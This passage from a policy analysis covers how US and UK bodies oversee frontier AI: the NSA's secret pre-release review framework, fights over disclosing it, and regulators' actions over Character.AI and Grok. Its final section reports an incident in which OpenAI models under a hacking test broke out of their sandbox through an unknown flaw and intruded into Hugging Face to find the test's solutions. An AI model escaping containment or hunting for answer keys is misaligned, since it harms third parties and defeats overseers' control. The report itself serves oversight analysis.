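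Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that developers have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. They can decline the programme, he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, but "You can't decline the label." The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a company would need some other legal ground to challenge a designation. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they might not know in advance whether a model would qualify, and that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become expected practice. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, according to PBS, but worried that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models.

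The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that testing would have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive model details could attract attackers.

### Who tests for biological and chemical weapons?

The order's threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that gave excellent help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The NSA has no equivalent duty to decide which models are dangerous in biology or chemistry.

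President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 divided classified testing by type of weapon. It assigned cyber tests to the NSA's AI Security Center, and nuclear and radiological tests to the Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA. For chemical and biological weapons, it called for the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the US center to plan future classified tests, and required the Energy Department to start a pilot project with suitable experts and facilities.

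The same bodies belong to TRAINS, whose responsibilities include chemistry and biology. So the likely arrangement is that the Energy Department's laboratories supply the secure facilities and much of the expertise, while the center coordinates the work and deals with developers. But NIST does not say which member runs the classified tests or where. Trump issued his own memorandum on AI and national security in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's summary of it mentions no biological or chemical testing.

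In American classified testing, TRAINS covers every kind of catastrophic misuse but has no threshold that leads to early access. The executive order has one, but only for cyber attacks, the danger evaluators can already test for most easily in the open.

### The August framework and its hidden text

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) noted that this came weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

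The order requires secrecy for the benchmark and its threshold but does not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that officials would not "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national-security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers are supposed to submit models nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access records, and the developer's employees apparently have limited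 access to it.

Limiting employees' access to a model could matter more than the review. A model can be dangerous before any customer has it: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. But a review of launch-ready models begins only after the developer has used them internally for some time.

Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that most worry US officials. This is understandable in a voluntary scheme, since a Chinese company has little reason to give the NSA a model before release.

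Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of executive power, requested the White House's AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers get early access, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

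The government's first release, in September, ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out almost everything except the involvement of Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer. The group then agreed with the government on which documents the government should produce. On 30 October the government declined to produce the key ones, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

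It did, however, supply an index of what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the contents:

| Records | Pages | Date | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 31 July | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" |
| 1 | 7 | 24 May | Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority |
| 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | Messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model |

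Even this short list shows that the scheme is in use, since officials sent more than two messages a week about trusted partners over those 12 weeks. The messages began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could have early access before they had finished the rules.

The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names than for withholding all seven pages of the framework. It says the names come from confidential customer lists, and a list of hospitals and utilities with early access could help an attacker. For the framework, the government now cites national security, though a government official spoke in August as if the document were unclassified. It also relies on an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice, which fits a draft better than rules that several companies have already seen. Bot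 Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

### The NSA's growing reach

At a conference in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that access could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside government, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. His wish goes beyond the executive order, which asks for early access only to models with advanced hacking ability.

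By December the NSA's role seemed larger than the order had suggested. VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or explain what rejection involved. If his report is accurate, the American government already has something close to the power to act that both institutes lack, even though the order disclaims any approval system.

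The two can coexist if companies comply without a legal duty. Companies depend on the government for contracts, and it has other powers over them. The Congressional Research Service noted that in the summer of 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. Defense One describes an export-control dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5, probably the same episode, in which parts of the NSA temporarily lost access too. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

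Legal authority matters more if the reports of rejected models are right. Officials need little authority to look at a model a company offers them. But if they can stop the company from selling it, the company and the public have good reason to ask which law allows this. The record the government cited on that question is the draft order it is withholding.

The best-described example of the NSA slowing research is in encryption. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had agreed to the administration's request to pause. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-driven work on cryptography at the NSA's request. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Reuters report, adds that Anthropic had stopped in October and Google had in effect stopped in November.

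The NSA was also considering wider restrictions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Researchers would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. Companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption and would have to show the agency major code-breaking discoveries before anyone else. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

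The security researcher Christopher Soghoian objected that nobody can monopolise a mathematical discovery, and that foreign companies could do the same work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly said that delaying legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A pause could still help if it gave defenders time to change their encryption before rivals caught up. It would do harm if it lasted longer than they needed, because defenders also rely on researchers to tell them which systems are weak. American companies also employ many foreign specialists, some of whom might not be allowed to read their own findings.

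### What Britain discloses

Less is publicly known about classified work in Britain. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, has helped the UK institute with test design and safer procedures, and the defence laboratory Dstl helps with dual-use science.

Britain's intelligence agencies also seem to get access to some models through the institute. In April Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Claude Mythos Preview that way. The NSA deals with developers directly, so the British institute has a role that the American institute may be losing. A developer may find it easier to share a model with a research body than with a spy agency, though that advantage will shrink if the research body routinely passes models to the spy agency.

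The public descriptions leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the arrangement. They omit which models the NCSC or Dstl tests in classified facilities, how many of the institute's staff hold clearances, what happens when a secret finding conflicts with a public one, and whether a developer that gives the institute a model can refuse to let GCHQ use it.

British law also makes it harder for outsiders to get information. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ, and other public bodies may withhold anything that GCHQ supplied or that relates to GCHQ. They can also refuse to confirm that a document exists. In the United States, Protect Democracy got almost nothing from the government, but it did get an index with dates and page counts. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can question GCHQ in private, but the law that sets out the committee's powers dates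 from 2013, ten years before the institute existed.

British access also depends on American rules, so a secret British arrangement with a developer is of limited use if a secret American one takes precedence. When the framework was new, Axios could not find out whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and the British government did not respond to its questions. A month later, British testing was interrupted for 17 days.

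### Who checks the NSA's judgement?

Some secrecy makes a test better. If a developer knew the exact questions and threshold, it could train a model to score just below the line and avoid the label. Scale keeps its chemistry test questions private for a similar reason. But an examination board can hide its questions and still publish the syllabus and the rules for appeals. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, arguing that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what it contains.

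Semafor's opinion column *Reed's view* compares the framework with drug approval and car safety, where the public would not accept secret methods. But it suggests that the government has little to hide yet, because the science of evaluating models is immature. That may be true of the tests, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, because outside criticism is most useful while a method is new.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on a structural problem, which is that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The UK institute made a mistake in its public work when a setup error gave the models extra starting access in Zero Energy. Readers can take that error into account because the institute disclosed it. A similar error in a classified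 test might remain unknown to everyone outside the agency.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities, cleared staff and defence contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

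The main drawback is the time required, which the federation considers manageable. A more difficult problem is that these centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the companies but less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. They could still find technical errors, but the United States would need someone like the congressional intelligence committees, or the civilian-led oversight that Representative Lori Trahan proposes in the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, to check the NSA's motives.

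### Did the public findings dry up?

In early June the administration told the US center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It is a weak source for who gave the order, but the attribution is consistent with a letter Senator Ted Budd addressed to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June.

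In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build on their work. He cited the center's DeepSeek reports, which had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the agency and the center to work together. He asked only that the center continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible".

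The center published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 12 days later. It also contributed to a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 that month and published draft guidance on uplift in November. So the halt was neither complete nor permanent, but the timing doesn't prove that Budd's letter changed anyone's mind.

Which models the center now reports on publicly may matter more than how much it publishes. Both model assessments dealt mainly with Chinese systems and included American models as comparisons. In late 2024, by contrast, the British and American institutes published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If the center reports openly on foreign models and privately on American ones, the public will learn less about the models Americans use most.

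How secrecy affects safety depends on who needs the information. A developer can fix its filter after a private warning, but a hospital deciding whether to replace old software needs to know how good attackers' tools have become, and a state regulator needs evidence to judge a company's claims. The NNSA case suggests that an agency can often give hospitals and regulators what they need without revealing secrets, since Anthropic published detection rates for its nuclear classifier and withheld the weapons knowledge.

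### Testers who also want to use the models

The NSA defends American systems, but it also spies and breaks codes, so a model that is dangerous in criminal hands may be valuable to the agency. In a memorandum issued three days after the executive order, Trump told national security agencies to form close partnerships with industry and get the best models without delay.

The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software, as one of 40 organisations with early access, according to Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The New York Times later reported that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Meanwhile, a joint task force of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command was working out how to run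 commercial models on top-secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* reports that most of the task force's technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center, to which Biden had assigned classified cyber testing.

Combining the roles has advantages. People who attack networks for a living know what a useful attack looks like, and the flaws they find can lead to repairs. VandeHei goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models thoroughly. That may be true of Washington in 2026, when the US center had a budget of $10 million, but it needn't always be true. Zero Energy shows that a civilian institute can run demanding tests with outside help.

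The conflict of interest is sharpest when a model finds a previously unknown flaw. A defender wants to repair it, while a spy may want to keep it for use against a foreign government. The executive order has no rule for flaws found during the NSA's own reviews. In the encryption case, the agency did warn the public, sooner than the companies had expected, and published advice on moving to stronger standards. But its proposal to see major code-breaking discoveries first would regularly let it choose between getting a flaw repaired and keeping it for spying.

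Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a developer limits how the government uses its models. In contract talks in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that a separate designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

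The Pentagon was not testing Claude for danger in that dispute, and Anthropic has continued to work with government evaluators. But the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Mythos while the department treated Anthropic as a risk. A developer that hands over an unprotected model for a safety review may reasonably wonder whether the reviewers will later want it for operations, and what would happen if the developer refused. The order allows for rules on how the government may use a model it receives. The government has withheld the seven pages that would show whether the framework contains such rules and how strict they are.

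## Who deals with everyday AI harms, and how do they differ from the institutes?

The agencies that deal with fraud, fake intimate images and misuse of personal data work under published laws that let them demand answers from a company even if it doesn't want to cooperate. The institutes test models only when developers agree, and the National Security Agency reviews models under rules that are mostly secret.

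### The American agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The law predates computers, but neither definition is limited to particular technologies, so the FTC can apply it to chatbots without waiting for Congress.

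Under Section 5, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gave the FTC a quicker penalty for one kind of harm. A platform that carries users' posts must remove an intimate image within 48 hours if the person in it validly reports that they did not consent to its publication. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million.

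The platforms' duty took effect on 19 May 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had written to major platforms, including Alphabet, Meta and Reddit, the week before (FTC, 2026). The FTC then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It does not appear to have sued any of them since.

Victims have to complain to the platform first. If the intimate image is still up after 48 hours, they can report the platform on a special website, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. Prosecutors deal with the people who post the images. Cole reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) that James Strahler received 15 years in prison, although his crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims.

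Each state also has an attorney general, who enforces the state's consumer laws and often works with other states' attorneys general. Axios reported that a group of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. California sued the company separately in November.

### The British agencies

Britain divides the work by subject. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data-protection law, which requires organisations to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) protects consumers from monopolies and misleading sales practices. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law without asking a court to rule, and to fine the company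 up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. It can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By January 2026, less than a year after the first duties took effect, Ofcom (2026) had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. One went to an AI nudification site that lacked robust age checks.

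In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding request for information. Neither institute could penalise a developer that ignored its questions.

### Character.AI, from a lawsuit to an auction

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played celebrities, cartoon characters, and supposed doctors and therapists. In 2024, a wrongful-death lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. Several states then began investigating the company. They identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

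The FTC started with a study. In September 2025 it ordered Character Technologies (the company behind the platform), Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children. It used section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it require companies to provide information for broad research without a specific law-enforcement purpose. More than a year later, the FTC does not seem to have published any findings.

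Private lawyers got results sooner. In January 2026 Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Kentucky also filed a complaint against the company. On 12 October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware and asked to sell nearly all its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

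The states now had to worry about what a buyer of Character.AI's assets would do with people's conversations. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Many users had reason to think the chats were confidential. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recounts that when two consumer groups tested the service, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep anything they shared private.

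Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general formally notified the court of their concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that they did not yet object to a sale but reserved the right to do so. The company had already restricted minors' access to some features, but the states replied that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them.

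At first the states made little progress. Rijo found that the 48-page draft contract for buyers contained none of the nine conditions the states had asked for (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). On 18 November the states secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of users' data (Oregon Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

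By then Character.AI had chosen an opening bidder for its app and user data, a company called Smirks and Pangs formed only the day before. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge allowed the bid only if the company named it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. Jones wanted the court to go further and halt it until someone had established whether Character.AI had any legal right to the data.

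On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court was to decide on 7 and 8 December whether to approve the deals, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Character.AI's chief executive says the new owner is committed to upholding safety standards, but the states had already found this sort of voluntary assurance inadequate.

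Two years after the lawsuit that prompted their investigation, the states had a monitor and a hearing, but neither they nor the FTC had announced a penalty. Bankruptcy helped the states by preventing the company from selling without a judge's permission, but it also showed that fines can collect only so much. The two winning bids came to about $52 million, some of it not in cash, which is less than a company would owe for 1,000 violations at the Take It Down Act's rate. The bankrupt company also has other creditors.

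### Grok and two British regulators

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to create or edit pictures. In early January 2026, people were using it to make and share undressed images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. The ICO contacted X and xAI on 7 January, according to the law firm RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026).

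X met Ofcom's deadline, but Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later X said it had introduced measures to stop people from creating intimate images with the Grok account. Ofcom welcomed the measures but continued the investigation, because X could still have broken the law before introducing them.

Over the following weeks Ofcom sent X a series of legally binding information requests. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts Ofcom controlled. The audit resembles an institute's safeguard test, except that Ofcom examined the version the public was already using and told the public in advance.

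The law did not cover everything that had gone wrong. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions: 

- users can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another
- it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them
- it cannot generate pornography.

The act can cover a chatbot without covering everything it makes. Ofcom could investigate whether X had let illegal images spread, because users share them with one another on X. But it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in xAI's separate Grok service, and could only consider whether that service needed age checks for pornography.

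Data-protection law reached further. On the same day, the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into how X and xAI had used people's personal data in Grok. In a fuller statement, the ICO (2026) said it would examine Grok's development as well as its deployment, including the safeguards. An image of a real person is personal data whether or not anyone shares it, so the ICO did not depend on X's role as a social network. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, called the ICO's route arguably more straightforward because its legal questions were not new. Parliament filled part of the remaining gap on 6 February, when it became a crime to create such an image or ask for one.

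By autumn Ofcom had narrowed its investigation of X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports that some accounts with no proof of age could still reach pornography on X in certain circumstances. X changed its systems as soon as Ofcom raised this. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case, without reaching a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

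It is less clear whether Grok itself had changed enough. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions new restrictions on the chatbot but also cites a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualised images of people when the user said those people had not consented. The article does not say who tested this or when, so the result may predate the new restrictions.

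Eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom had not published the provisional decision that must come before any fine. It hoped to give another update before the end of the year. The ICO had not announced an outcome either. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* that Ofcom officials kept that option open in January but warned that they would have to clear a "high bar".

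Ofcom started its investigation quickly, and X announced its first changes within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, probably because of public anger as well as the threat of a fine. Finishing the investigation takes longer because of the legal procedure. X has a right to see the provisional findings and answer them before Ofcom decides, and it can then appeal to a tribunal. A government would find it hard to run such a procedure in the weeks before a developer releases a model.

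### Complaints and compulsion

A regulator usually begins with a complaint or a news report. It demands documents, reaches a provisional view, hears the company's reply and publishes a decision, which the company can challenge in court. American agencies follow a slightly different process and often have to sue to get the remedy they want. The institutes begin with a model that a developer has shared under a confidential agreement, and that may not have harmed anyone.

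The two methods also produce different evidence. An institute may see an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which few regulators do. A regulator can obtain internal messages, complaint records and marketing plans to learn what a company knew and how it responded to warnings. An institute that reports a weakness must rely on the developer's account of the fix unless it can test the model again.

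The FTC has begun to investigate the same incidents that worry the institutes. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Axios reports that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and that it planned to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the start of the inquiry to the summer. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the FTC had made the inquiry public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House.

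The subpoenas give the FTC a legal right to information that the US center can only request. But the FTC has to find a consumer who suffered an unfair or deceptive practice, and an agent that hacks a stranger's website has not obviously deceived a customer. This may be why the FTC wants the marketing materials, since a company that advertised its models as safe while it knew of serious incidents could have misled its users. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, so the FTC is closer to the White House than its formal independence suggests.

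Regulators can also work informally. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data after it examined their practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) describes these as commitments to improve, so some of the work may not be done yet.

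The ICO's dealings with Meta are even more like an institute's. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), it spoke to the company about its legal duties before Meta launched its Muse AI product in Britain in November. Meta then agreed to a voluntary scheme under which the ICO will monitor the technology and users' feedback. But Meta knows that the ICO, unlike an institute, can investigate and fine it if the scheme fails.

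The following table compares the regulators with the institutes, starting with the five tests of a separate track.

| | Regulators | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate defined by severity | No; the type of wrong matters, such as deception or misuse of data | Largely, but it also covers fraud and child abuse images | Largely, but it also covers competition with other countries |
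| Cleared staff and threat information | Seldom needed for everyday cases | Through the NCSC and Dstl; number of cleared staff not public | Through the agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Access to models | Usually the public version, plus company records | Before release, if the developer and Washington allow it | Before release, if the developer agrees |
| Someone able to act | Yes, the regulator itself or a court | Developers and ministers, with no general power to stop a release | Developers, the NSA and the White House, on unclear legal authority |
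| Oversight | Courts, legislators and the press | Parliament, but no body clearly covers its classified work | Congress, but control is split between Commerce and the White House |
| Timing | Mostly after harm | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Legal powers over developers | Compulsory information, orders and, in many cases, fines | None | None |
| Publicity | Announces cases and publishes decisions | Publishes many results and methods | Reports openly mainly on Chinese models |
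| Staff | On the order of a thousand each at the FTC, Ofcom and the ICO, mostly on other work | More than 100 technical staff | Very small, with a budget of $10 million |

The regulators do well on action and oversight, and the institutes do better on early access and threat information, but neither group does well on all four. A regulator's larger staff is less of an advantage than it looks, because Ofcom has to oversee broadband and broadcasting as well as chatbots, and few of its employees could evaluate a model's knowledge of virology.

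### Why do the bodies facing the worst harm have the weakest powers?

Ofcom can fine a website for not answering a letter, but the UK institute can't require an AI developer to answer one, even if the developer's model might help someone make a nerve agent. In British policing, by contrast, Parliament accepted that a graver threat justified stronger powers, so officers can hold a terrorism suspect for up to 14 days without charge, compared with four days for other serious crimes.

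The institutes' newness only partly explains why they lack the regulators' legal powers. The FTC and the ICO could apply Section 5 and data-protection law, which existed long before chatbots, while the institutes had no older statute to use. But Ofcom's online safety powers are also new. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, days before Sunak launched the UK institute. Congress has also passed the Take It Down Act, which covers realistic fake nudes, another recent problem.

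The comparison with Ofcom isn't entirely fair, because the government published its first detailed plan for online safety in 2019. At that pace, legislation on frontier models that ministers began planning in 2023 would become law in 2027. If novelty is the main reason for the difference in powers, that difference should shrink over the next few years, and the reported clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be an early sign of that.

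Fear of slowing the industry better explains Washington's approach. It led Trump to shorten the government's early access to models, yet the same government has sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. These actions are compatible because a compulsory test before release might delay a product, whereas a company under investigation after release has to spend money and lawyers' time but can keep selling.

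This explains why the institutes can't block a release, but it doesn't explain as well why they can't demand information. A developer could hand over its own safety tests and incident records without delaying anything, and the FTC's 50-page demands show that the American government is willing to impose that burden. The reluctance could still come from fear of regulation in general, or of a first step towards licensing, but not from concern about lost time.

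Officials and developers also argue that good testing depends on cooperation, which compulsion could damage. The ICO's experience is evidence that companies can still cooperate with a regulator that has legal power over them. Meta agreed to monitoring by the ICO, which can fine it, and ten developers made changes without waiting for penalties. They may have cooperated because of the legal threat. X likewise answered Ofcom's first questions within a week, before Ofcom had used any formal power.

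But a privacy regulator asks for less than an institute does. Meta can explain its privacy settings without revealing much of commercial value, whereas an institute may want access to an unfinished model with its safeguards off. The ICO's record shows that legal powers and voluntary help can coexist, but developers might not give an institute the same help under threat of penalties.

A fourth explanation is that victims campaign for laws on intimate images. Legislators can easily understand their suffering, and a prosecutor can point to a particular picture. Nobody has yet lost a relative to a pathogen that a chatbot helped to make, so the institutes lack the pressure that usually produces strong laws. This would also explain why ministers talked more about compulsory testing after agents attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026.

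The institutes are also weak partly because governments have given powers to other bodies. In the United States, the White House and, reportedly, the NSA have already held back particular models, so the difference in practical power is smaller than the difference in legal power. But a developer there has fewer protections than X has in the Ofcom case, where the regulator must publish its reasons and a tribunal can overturn its decision.

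To prevent a catastrophe, the institutes need the power to compel companies to provide information much more than they need the regulators' penalties, because officials can use information before anyone is hurt. A fine of 10% of revenue can make a social network take illegal images seriously, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and Character.AI could not survive as a business until the states had finished acting against it. Ofcom uses a £30,000 fine to enforce a pornography site's duty to provide information.

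## Which cases fall between the two kinds of body?

Responding to some harms takes both the regulators' legal powers and the institutes' early access to models, and responding to others takes work that neither kind of body does. In the four cases below, the people who first learned of the harm often had little power to act.

### Everyday crimes in a security institute

Fraud and the making of child abuse images are everyday crimes, but both have been within the UK institute's remit since it gained a criminal misuse team in February 2025. Victims, banks and the police usually learn of them first. Police and prosecutors can pursue the offender, and Ofcom can act against a website that spreads the images, but the institute can do neither. Its misuse team does research, and in his letter to Onwurah, Kyle mentioned no duty to take reports from victims or investigate suspects.

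The institute can contribute earlier than the police, who would normally see a model only once criminals had it. Its testers could check before release whether the model will imitate a relative's voice for a fraudster, or whether its filters reliably block abuse images, and then tell the developer what they found.

Kyle wrote that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, but he did not say how to measure seriousness. Fraud is serious mainly because it is so common, whereas child abuse is grave in every case. If seriousness depends on total harm, it is hard to see why biased lending decisions, which could affect millions of people, fell outside the institute's remit.

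### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported that an AI agent system had broken into part of the company's network. The system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and told law enforcement, but did not know whose model the system used.

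Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals of cyber requests. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software packages and used the flaw to get online. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test.

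Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI accepts that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies' security teams made contact.

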